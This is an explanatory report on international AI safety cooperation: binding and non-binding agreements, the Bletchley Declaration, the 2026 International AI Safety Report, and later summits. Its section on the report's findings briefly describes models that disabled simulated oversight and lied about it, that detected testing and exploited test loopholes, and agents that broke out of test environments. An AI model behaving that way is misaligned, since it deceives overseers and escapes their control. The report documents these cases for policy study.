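# International frameworks for cooperation on AI safety and capacity-building

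## What a cooperation framework between states is and how far it binds

International frameworks for cooperation on AI are the texts that governments agree on and the standing bodies through which they work together. They range from two-page summit declarations to legally binding treaties. Canada adopted the first national AI strategy in 2017. A few years later, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, a progress report from the Washington think tank Brookings, counted at least 60 countries with some form of AI policy. International work in that period dealt mostly with ethical principles, technical standards and joint research. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off much more activity, which *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes as confusing to look at but well suited to a fast-moving technology.

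Kerry and colleagues find that nearly every government statement on the subject aims both to gain the benefits of AI and to manage its risks. Between states, these aims become a wish to reduce the dangers they all share and to spread the capacity to use and govern AI beyond the few countries that have it. Many poorer countries care more about capacity and treat AI governance as part of a wider development agenda.

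### The basic terms

Discussions of shared dangers usually concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. The threshold rises whenever a developer releases a better model, so the term covers different systems in a 2023 text than in a 2026 text. A general-purpose model is not built for a single task, so its abilities are hard to list in advance. Kerry and colleagues note that the quality of language models' code surprised the models' developers.

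An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might set a model fifty computer-security exercises and count how many it solves, or request help with a dangerous virus in a hundred different phrasings and record how often the model refuses. The score depends on details such as how many attempts the testers allow and which tools they let the model use, so a bare number is not much use to another government without the method behind it. A safety institute is a government body that runs such tests and studies the risks of advanced models, whatever its official name. (Britain's is the AI Security Institute.)

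Development agencies used the term "capacity-building" long before it was applied to AI. In Agenda 21, the programme that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, it covers a country's human, scientific, technological, organisational, institutional and resource capabilities. Rather than just paying for a clinic, a donor that builds capacity trains the nurses and helps the health ministry learn to plan and budget, so that the country can run the next clinic by itself. The term is broad enough to include both a two-day workshop and a new university, so a promise of capacity-building with no numbers attached is almost impossible to break. Applied to AI, the term also covers data and computing power.

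### Why governments want to cooperate at all

The most obvious reason for states to cooperate is that AI models and the harms they cause cross borders. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others, and a criminal in any of them can use it to attack a hospital somewhere else. Kerry and colleagues think governments began working together on AI so quickly because they saw that domestic rules alone would not be enough.

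Skill at testing is also scarce. According to Kerry and colleagues, only a few nations and large companies had the money and data to build the most advanced models up to the end of 2024. The people who know how to test those models tend to work in the same countries and companies. A government without a large AI industry can borrow that expertise from another government or rely on the developer's own claims about its models.

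A country that makes its developers test thoroughly and hold back models that fail accepts delays and lost sales, while the added safety benefits everyone. Developers elsewhere may pick up the customers. Each government would therefore like the others to adopt such rules first. An agreement can help with this, but only if its members can check whether the others keep to it. Brookings also pointed out that where national rules diverge, companies have to build different versions of a product for different markets, which is hardest on small firms.

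Rivalry between states limits how far they cooperate. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among allies, and only narrow agreement in groups that include both the United States and China. If they are right, the frameworks with the most members will probably contain the weakest promises.

### Binding and non-binding agreements

International lawyers distinguish treaties, which international law governs, from political commitments, which rest only on politics and morality. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), a set of guidelines for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, classes both as agreements because in both the participants consent to a commitment about their future behaviour.

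The newest attempt to distinguish binding from non-binding agreements comes from the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that works on clarifying international law. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented draft conclusions from the commission's drafting committee in June 2026. The draft defines a non-binding agreement as a written one that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on the participants' shared intention, which lawyers have to assess case by case. A sentence in the text stating that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient". Members of the commission disagreed over those words. One view was that such a sentence should create a presumption, but others objected that the rest of a text might contradict it, for example with a clause on settling disputes.

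A document's title does little to settle whether it is legally binding. Hollis recounts a case in which the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the "agreed minutes" of a meeting. Bahrain's minister later protested that he had never intended to conclude a treaty, but the International Court of Justice held that the minutes bound his country anyway. The same court treated a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya as binding, partly because it had a clause on entry into force. The South China Sea tribunal, however, found that a text containing the words "undertake" and "agree" was not a treaty, since China had repeatedly called it a political document.

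### One promise in five forms

In this hypothetical example, several governments want to promise to share the results of their tests on new frontier models with one another. The wordings follow common practice.

In a summit declaration, a provision on sharing test results would probably read, *"We recognise the importance of sharing test results and encourage all countries to do so."* A declaration is a joint political statement. Conferences commonly draft and approve declarations, but states do not sign and ratify them, as the Department of Justice Canada explains. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* adds that governments often choose the title "declaration" to show that they are not taking on obligations. There are exceptions, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China, which is a treaty. Under the summit wording above, a partner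 who receives no test results can ask why and complain in public, but cannot cite a broken promise, because the wording only encourages sharing.

Two safety institutes would more likely sign a memorandum of understanding that says, *The Participants intend to share the results of their evaluations within thirty days of completing them.* The US Department of Energy's *International Agreement* definition lists memoranda and statements of intent as examples of informal arrangements without legal force. The partner now has a deadline to cite. It may also have a procedure to follow, since memoranda often contain clauses like the samples in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, a talk by a British treaty lawyer (Hill, 2024). In these samples, the participants settle disputes by consultation or negotiation, and either can leave on six months' written notice. An institute that doesn't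 receive the results can therefore call a meeting, stop sending its own results, or leave the arrangement, but it has no legal claim to its partner's results.

At the United Nations, the same idea could be worded as "The General Assembly encourages Member States to share the results of their evaluations." According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and only Security Council resolutions have the potential to bind. A partner could not use the Assembly's resolution to demand anything from a particular country, but it could cite it. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, says Assembly decisions carry the weight of world opinion and moral authority. The Assembly can also start work within the UN. Its 2024 Global Digital Compact, for example, started the process of creating a scientific panel on AI.

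A convention can make cooperation a legal duty, for example: *Each Party shall share the results of its evaluations with the other Parties within thirty days of completing them.* The duty applies once the convention is in force, and only to states that have consented to be bound, usually by ratifying it. Those states must perform it in good faith. If one does not, Hollis explains, an injured partner may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts such as withholding information owed under a different treaty. Countermeasures must be temporary, reversible and in proportion to the injury. If the breach is serious enough, the partner may suspend or end the treaty. It can take the matter to a court only if both sides have accepted that court's jurisdiction.

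The founding agreement of an organisation is normally a treaty too, and may include a clause such as *Members shall send the results of their evaluations to the Secretariat, which shall pass them to all Members.* Members can then demand the results, as they could under a convention, and they also gain a permanent staff that can pursue late submissions and keep records after the ministers who signed have left office. However, Hollis points out that a treaty can set up an organisation without necessarily creating other kinds of obligation. If the founding text covers only offices, votes and budgets, members may be entitled to take part in the organisation but not to receive any test results.

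### Reading the verbs

Treaties usually use the verb "shall", which Hollis and Hill both list as a mark of a binding text, along with "parties" and "obligations". They list "participants" and "commitments" as marks of a non-binding text. "Commit to" is therefore easy to misread, because in everyday English it makes a very firm promise, but drafters use "commitments" as the political counterpart of legal obligations. A government that signs a text saying *We commit to share test results* has promised to act and loses credibility if it doesn't, but it does not break the law.

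"Intend to" is weaker, because a government can state its plans truthfully and later change them. "Recognise" expresses a view without any plan to act. By Hollis's definition, a list of agreed views is not even an agreement, since an agreement needs some commitment about what the participants will do. "Encourage" leaves the action to others, often companies or other states.

British and American lawyers read the word "will" differently. Hill recommends it instead of "shall" for non-binding texts. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, in a copy archived in 2008, warns that for the United States "will" may express a binding commitment, and that some American memoranda of understanding are binding agreements. It recommends "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. A memorandum between the United Kingdom and the United States is therefore safer if it expressly states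 its legal status.

The rest of a clause matters as much as whether its verb is "shall" or "intend". *Each Party shall work towards sharing test results, as appropriate* could appear in a binding convention, but a breach would be very hard to prove. *The Participants intend to send full results within thirty days* has no legal force, yet everyone can tell whether the results arrived on time. Readers can assess any clause by asking who is to act, what they are to do and by when, and how the others would find out.

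Hollis thinks legal form matters less than one might suppose because, countermeasures aside, the consequences of breaking a political commitment may not be very different from those of breaking a treaty. When North Korea went back on a political commitment to suspend uranium enrichment, the United States suspended promised aid and pressed for sanctions. The non-binding recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, have become the global standard against money laundering and terrorist financing. Non-binding texts can also become law later. Governments followed a voluntary procedure for trade in hazardous chemicals before they wrote it into the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, and the US Congress put the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds into a statute in 2003.

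These are favourable cases, however. The United States could withhold aid from North Korea, and the diamond rules gained force because a legislature chose to act. When nobody checks a political commitment and the governments have nothing to withhold from each other, only concern for their reputation holds them to it. But governments have good reasons to choose the non-binding form. Hollis mentions lack of time and uncertainty about the subject, and both apply to AI. Some governments also know they could not get a treaty through the approvals their own law requires.

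### The main cases by date

| Date | Case |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments at a summit in Britain adopt the Bletchley Declaration, on the "substantial risks" of frontier AI |
| April 2024 | Britain and the United States sign a memorandum on joint work by their safety institutes |
| May 2024 | The Seoul summit takes place; summits in Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) follow |
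| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva; an incident channel comes later |
| September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature |
| September 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, which includes capacity-building |
| November 2024 | The international network of safety institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco |
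| July 2025 | China proposes a world AI cooperation organisation; the United States starts a programme to export American AI |
| Autumn 2026 | The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration appear |

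## The Bletchley Declaration and its "substantial risks"

Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, at the start of a two-day summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. The list includes all the G7 countries, as well as China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries on it, and Russia is absent. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

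As is usual in a non-binding declaration, the governments "affirm", "recognise" and "welcome" various things, and the strongest verb they use is "resolve".

### How rivals came to endorse one text

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the summit. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), his government published five objectives for it on 4 September and a discussion paper on frontier AI on 25 October, so delegates arrived knowing which risks concerned the host. The first objective was a shared understanding of those risks, which is easier for rivals to agree on than a rule.

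The decision to invite China was contested. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled that some people had opposed the invitation and others had thought China would never agree to a text. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, judged that the invitation was politically difficult but correct, and that Britain was well placed to act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing.

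Two weeks before the summit, President Xi Jinping had announced China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for keeping AI under human control and for stopping terrorists and criminals from misusing it, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that attended the summit. The Bletchley text raises the same two concerns, so endorsing it probably required little compromise from China. The declaration also places no limits on what a country may build. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who spoke for China, told the opening session that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI, Reuters reported.

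The declaration also suited the United States, whose government was setting up a safety institute at the time, because it supports both safety testing and more expertise inside governments.

### The passage, clause by clause

The Bletchley Declaration uses the phrase "substantial risks" in its fourth paragraph. In the third, it describes the risks from AI already used in housing, employment, health care and justice as "significant". It does not explain whether a substantial risk is greater than a significant one.

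The declaration's fourth paragraph, on frontier AI, covers the most advanced general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities. A program that only designs proteins could therefore count.

The declaration's central sentence begins, "Substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". Intentional misuse is when someone uses a model to do harm, such as a criminal who has it write ransomware. Unintended issues of control arise when a system causes harm by doing something its makers and users did not intend. The governments link these control issues to "alignment with human intent". Alignment is the field's term for getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it.

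"Issues of control" is a mild and very broad phrase. It could describe an AI agent that deletes a company's backups because someone told it to free up disk space, or a system that nobody could shut down. Sunak was blunter in his speech, which mentioned the extreme risk of losing control of AI completely. The Declaration's sentence also hedges twice, with "may" and "potential", so a government that endorses it accepts only that such risks are possible.

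The governments attribute these issues "in part" to capabilities that people do not fully understand and therefore find hard to predict. For example, a model that gains general programming skill can also become able to write malware, and its developer may discover this only by testing the finished model. The phrase "in part" allows for other causes, but the governments do not name any.

The declaration then expresses special concern about fields "such as" cybersecurity and biotechnology, which leaves the list open. It treats disinformation separately, as an existing risk that frontier AI may "amplify". The UK government's announcement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), blurs this distinction by listing cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation together as causes of particular concern.

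The declaration's best-known words, on the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", are in a separate sentence from the one on "substantial risks". The governments attribute this potential to the models' "most significant capabilities". The sentence gives the severity of the possible harm but not its likelihood, and the text does not say that a substantial risk means a risk of catastrophe. A risk can be substantial because a moderate harm is likely, or because an enormous harm is possible though unlikely.

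### What the governments left open

The declaration does not specify how likely or how large a harm must be, or whose judgement counts, in deciding whether a particular model poses a substantial risk.

Suppose tests show that a new model raises a novice's chance of producing a dangerous toxin from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. One government could call the risk substantial because the chance has grown tenfold, while another could disagree because ninety-nine novices out of a hundred would still fail. Both would be keeping to the declaration, which allows each country to classify risks according to its "national circumstances". Even if both governments call the risk substantial, they have resolved only to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

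Participants at Bletchley also discussed firmer ideas. According to the UK government's summary, they agreed that common international safety standards were needed and that these should be scientifically measurable. Some suggested treating models as dangerous until proven safe, perhaps once a model crossed a capability threshold, which would create "gates" to pass before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to set standards for how often a machine may fail or surprise its users. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need legal backing. The participants deferred these ideas to later summits, and governments returned to thresholds at Seoul in 2024, under the name "severe risks".

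The loose wording is defensible. The United States and China endorsed the same text on the dangers of frontier AI, and Sunak presented it as the first international statement of its kind. A numerical estimate of the risk would also have been hard to justify in November 2023. Britain was only just launching its safety institute, and governments had admitted they could not predict what the models would do, so they could not say how likely a disaster was. Any figure based on the models of 2023 would soon have been out of date.

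The argument against the declaration is that its promise is too vague for any government to break. A country could endorse it, do nothing for years, and claim that it had not yet encountered a substantial risk. One of the academics whose reactions the University of Oxford collected asked why governments were so reluctant to take any step towards hard regulation, and warned them not to use frontier AI as an excuse for leaving the known harms of existing systems unregulated.

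The loose wording was probably the right choice for a first meeting, but there is little evidence that it was necessary. China's own initiative supported a testing system based on levels of AI risk, so Beijing was not against grading risks in principle. It is less clear whether it would have accepted a shared grading with results that other countries could see.

### What developing countries got

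The declaration contains one sentence on capacity-building, in which the governments welcome policies geared to development that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". The sentence also mentions sustainable growth and the development gap. It does not commit anyone to adopting or funding such a policy, and the word "could" leaves the benefit uncertain. It includes no sum, deadline or list of recipients.

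Other passages touch on the subject without naming it. The governments want AI to serve public services, food security and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They note the importance of "bridging the digital divide", and they resolve to include more countries in their cooperation on frontier risks and to support an "internationally inclusive" network of scientific research. These passages give a poorer country reasonable grounds to ask to join that network, but not to ask for computing power.

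The declaration also mentions "developing relevant public sector capability", but as something each country does for itself. A rich government that hires testers for its own safety institute fully carries out this part of the text.

Participants discussed developing countries' needs more concretely in the meetings. They pointed out that these countries may lack the technology to design and develop AI but will still feel its effects, and some put access to data and computing power among the top priorities. The Chinese delegation urged the summit to close the "governance capacity gap", according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

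The money came from outside the declaration. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for a programme called AI for Development, which was to work with innovators and institutions across Africa. The minister who reported this sum in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also mentioned £118 million that Britain was investing in AI skills at home, more than the whole group had pledged for Africa.

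### The agenda for cooperation

Near the end of the declaration, the governments set a two-part agenda. The first part is to identify the risks that concern them all, build a shared scientific understanding of them, and keep it up to date as the models improve. The second is to build "risk-based policies" in their own countries. These are to include more transparency from the companies that develop frontier AI, suitable evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and more expertise and research in the public sector.

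Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported that the countries saw a need for a common approach to oversight. The declaration itself is looser. The governments aim to build a shared understanding of the risks, but each sets its own policies. They recognise that their approaches may differ and promise to collaborate on policy only "as appropriate".

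Both parts led to further agreements within a day. A smaller group of countries agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release, and safety institutes took up that work. To build the shared understanding, the countries at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific report.

### From a commission to a regular report

The UK government's statement *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2 November 2023) sets out the terms of a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The writers were to summarise existing research rather than produce new material, and to make no policy recommendations. Britain would supply the secretariat, and the participating countries would send representatives to an advisory panel. The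 statement's list of countries includes Mexico, which is not on the declaration's list.

Sunak cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, as the project's inspiration, and said that every country had committed to nominate experts. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also thought the project could come to play a similar role.

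An interim edition appeared in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. By then the project had dropped the name "State of the Science". The UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* announced it as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, supported by over 30 nations. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*).

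The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a BISI briefing with the same title (2026).

More than 30 people wrote the report under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, the advisory panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers had full discretion over the content and took up the comments they found appropriate, while the panel gave only technical feedback. Governments therefore could not remove findings they disliked, though they don't have to accept them. The British government still owns the copyright, and its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute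 in Quebec.

Twenty-nine countries nominated members of the 2026 panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Mexico and New Zealand are new since the Bletchley list, China remains, and the United States is gone. American scientists still took part. People at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the report, and people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft helped review it. The loss of the United States is more political than scientific, because the country with the leading AI companies no longer officially backs the report.

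Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They cite the Bletchley Declaration for this focus. They also wanted to complement the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose first report informed a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings.

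### What the 2026 edition found on the risks named at Bletchley

Bengio and colleagues report strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer disclosed that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Abilities were uneven, though, and one system that finished in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students solved no problems in a professional one. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether AI had increased the overall number or severity of attacks, because better detection would also make the figures rise.

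They had seen no reports of a real-world attack that AI carried out from start to finish without human help. This finding is now out of date. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies from test environments that were supposed to be secure.

Biotechnology shows how hard it is to infer risk from test scores. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But direct evidence of such help is mixed. Studies compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. For legal and safety reasons, they usually use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Earlier studies found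 little or no effect, while a more recent one found substantial help from models without safeguards. Specialised biological tools are less protected than chatbots, and one survey of 375 such tools found safeguards of any kind on only 3%.

The evidence on disinformation is less alarming. In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text. Real disinformation campaigns also use AI-written text, but Bengio and colleagues found that this was not yet widespread. Labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing its influence.

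On control, the International AI Safety Report 2026 focuses on the most severe risks the Bletchley phrase covers, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. A system would need the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. As of February 2026, the report judged that AI systems lacked these abilities but showed early signs of them. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The length of task that AI agents can handle alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

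Experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI, with some considering it implausible and others thinking it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues therefore call it a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. Better testing may not settle the question soon, because models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes it harder for the safety institutes to find dangerous abilities before a model is released.

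## The later AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The governments at Bletchley left thresholds and common standards to later meetings. Three more summits have followed, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The number of countries endorsing the main text grew from 28 at Bletchley to 89 in New Delhi. Over the same period, the passages on frontier AI became shorter, and the New Delhi text had none.

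### Seoul and the plan for thresholds

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the two-day Seoul summit, which produced three texts. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprinted them all in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration and a short annex on safety science, in which they stated their ambition to build a network of safety institutes. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement.

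The leaders represented the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, all of which are rich. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", already a wider aim than that of the Bletchley summit, which had focused on safety. They made no promises about particular dangers. For poorer countries, they called for cooperation to "bridge AI and digital divides between and within countries".

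The ministers were more specific, using the term "severe risks" and planning to identify the level at which a frontier model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". A mitigation is any safeguard that lowers a risk, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. The ministers' wording therefore refers to how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards were missing or broken.

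An agreed threshold would have settled the kind of disagreement that the Bletchley text allowed. For instance, if governments had agreed that any tenfold increase in a novice's chance of making a toxin was severe, none of them could have dismissed a model that caused such an increase. They would still have needed to agree on how to measure that chance, which is difficult because testers cannot ask novices to make real toxins.

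The ministers gave two examples of dangerous capabilities. The first is a model's ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The second is a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, such as by bypassing safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The second example is much clearer than Bletchley's "issues of control". In the first, however, the ministers set no numerical threshold for "meaningfully", and "non-state actors" excludes governments that might use a model for the same purpose. The examples also omit cyberattacks, which the Bletchley text singled out.

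The ministers wanted to judge models on more than capability. Their possible criteria include a model's safeguards, foreseeable misuses, reach, and the larger system it is part of. This makes sense because the same model is more dangerous with access to a laboratory's ordering system than in a homework app. But the additional criteria make it harder to write a simple numerical threshold.

The passage is a weak promise. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. At most, this obliged each government to offer a proposal, which the others could reject. Unlike the Bletchley resolutions, the plan had a deadline, about nine months away. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government described the outcome as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds".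 The ministers' sentence doesn't include the word "shared", so each country could have set its own thresholds.

### Who signed in Seoul, and what poorer countries got

Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Ministerial Statement. Mexico and New Zealand joined as new signatories, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed both documents.

China's absence from the signatories matters most, because Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models. Chinese officials attended in person, and the UK government reported that they took part in the second day's discussions on safety, but it gave no reason why China had not signed. China's own governance initiative had supported grading AI by level of risk, so dislike of the thresholds may not be the reason.

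The ministers were "committed to promoting AI education including through capacity-building". They also recognised a need for joint research and talent development with developing countries, to improve those countries' ability to design, develop and use AI. "Committed" is firmer than Bletchley's "welcome", and designing AI is a more ambitious goal than using it. However, the ministers named no sum, deadline or responsible body, so nobody could show that a country had failed to do its part.

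### How far governments relied on companies

On the first day of the summit, 16 AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main passages. Each company agreed to set the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

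Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, explained that under the governments' plan, companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set the thresholds at which risks become severe. The countries' thresholds would have given outsiders a standard for judging the companies' thresholds. Without that standard, each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. The leaders in Seoul only noted the company commitments in their declaration and did not promise to check whether anyone kept them.

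The UK government was still adding signatories in February 2025, according to the update notes to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the total reached 20. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR counted 12 companies with published frontier AI safety policies. The other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published theirs in November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

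### What became of the thresholds

In January 2025, a month before the deadline, a nonprofit called the Future Society and its partners asked the Paris participants and the safety institutes to provide concrete thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts this appeal and makes a similar case. The governments in Paris did not act on the appeal.

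A year later, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that still nobody had published a single authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds for severe risk. They described governments' thresholds as vague or high-level.

The company thresholds are a poor substitute because they vary so much. Jackson and colleagues compared the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. Amazon asks whether a model would enable someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Magic, a company that builds coding models, asks among other things whether a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google's threshold refers to extra harm "at severe scale", which leaves open how much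 harm is severe. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had not specified a threshold. The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's.

The plan for the thresholds probably failed because nobody was responsible for it. Bengio's scientific report, which the ministers supported in the same statement, was ready in time for Paris, but it already had a chair and a secretariat. The thresholds had neither, and the next host wanted a different kind of summit.

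*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign whose supporters worldwide still want clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that everyone should find unacceptable.

### Paris

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. Participants came from more than 100 countries. The summit produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence, which is a different text from the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

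The copy of the Paris summit declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. A few days later, TechCentral.ie put the number of countries at 61 in *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025). China signed this time, as did seven African countries, compared with three at Bletchley and Seoul.

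The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but those words come at the end of a list that starts with "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical". In a short paragraph on trust and safety, they praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note "the voluntary commitments launched there". The only danger they name in that paragraph is to "information integrity", which roughly means the danger of disinformation. The statement does not mention frontier AI, severe risks or the governments' own plan for thresholds.

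The statement has much more on capacity. The signatories stressed the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build it, and some of them launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support projects in areas such as data, computing power, talent and financing. That list describes what poorer countries lack better than Bletchley or Seoul had. The statement does not specify how much money the platform would have. It also covers subjects that were marginal at the earlier summits, including AI's energy use and its effects on jobs.

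### Why the United States and Britain declined

The American government did not immediately explain why it had not signed, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. Vice President JD Vance's speech is the best guide to its thinking. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) quotes his warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Vance also said that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and he criticised the costs that EU rules on privacy and online services impose on small companies. He warned against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian states, apparently with China in mind.

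Most of this was an argument against European law. The Paris statement would not have regulated any company. It did support further talks on AI governance at the UN, and its signatories wanted to avoid "market concentration", an aim that American companies had reason to dislike.

Britain thought the statement was too thin, whereas Washington had worried about too much government. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address "harder questions" about national security, Hallam reported. The spokesman also gave a more general reason, that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest.

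### New Delhi

More countries and organisations joined the New Delhi summit's declaration than any other in the series, and its text was the softest. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days. The resulting 89 countries and two organisations make up the total of 91 reported in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

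The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, the first time since Bletchley that all three had backed a summit text. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel also endorsed it, as did twelve African countries. Nigeria, which had joined the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts, did not.

The declaration never uses the term "capacity-building", but most of it is about access to AI and the skills to use it. It refers to several voluntary initiatives:

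| Initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Spreading successful uses of AI from one region to others |
| Trusted AI Commons | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooling research capabilities among institutions |
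| Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook | Guidance on training people for an economy that uses AI |

The health ministry in Tanzania, which endorsed the declaration, might want software to help nurses read X-rays. It could look in the Impact Commons for a similar project elsewhere and in the Trusted AI Commons for a way to test the software, which could save it months of work. If it then needed computing power or money to train the nurses, the declaration does not identify anyone it could ask.

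The declaration's verbs are very cautious. The governments "take note of" most of the initiatives, a phrase that in UN practice expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of a few pages. By the usual tests of who is to act, what they are to do and by when, the declaration contains almost no demands on the countries that endorsed it.

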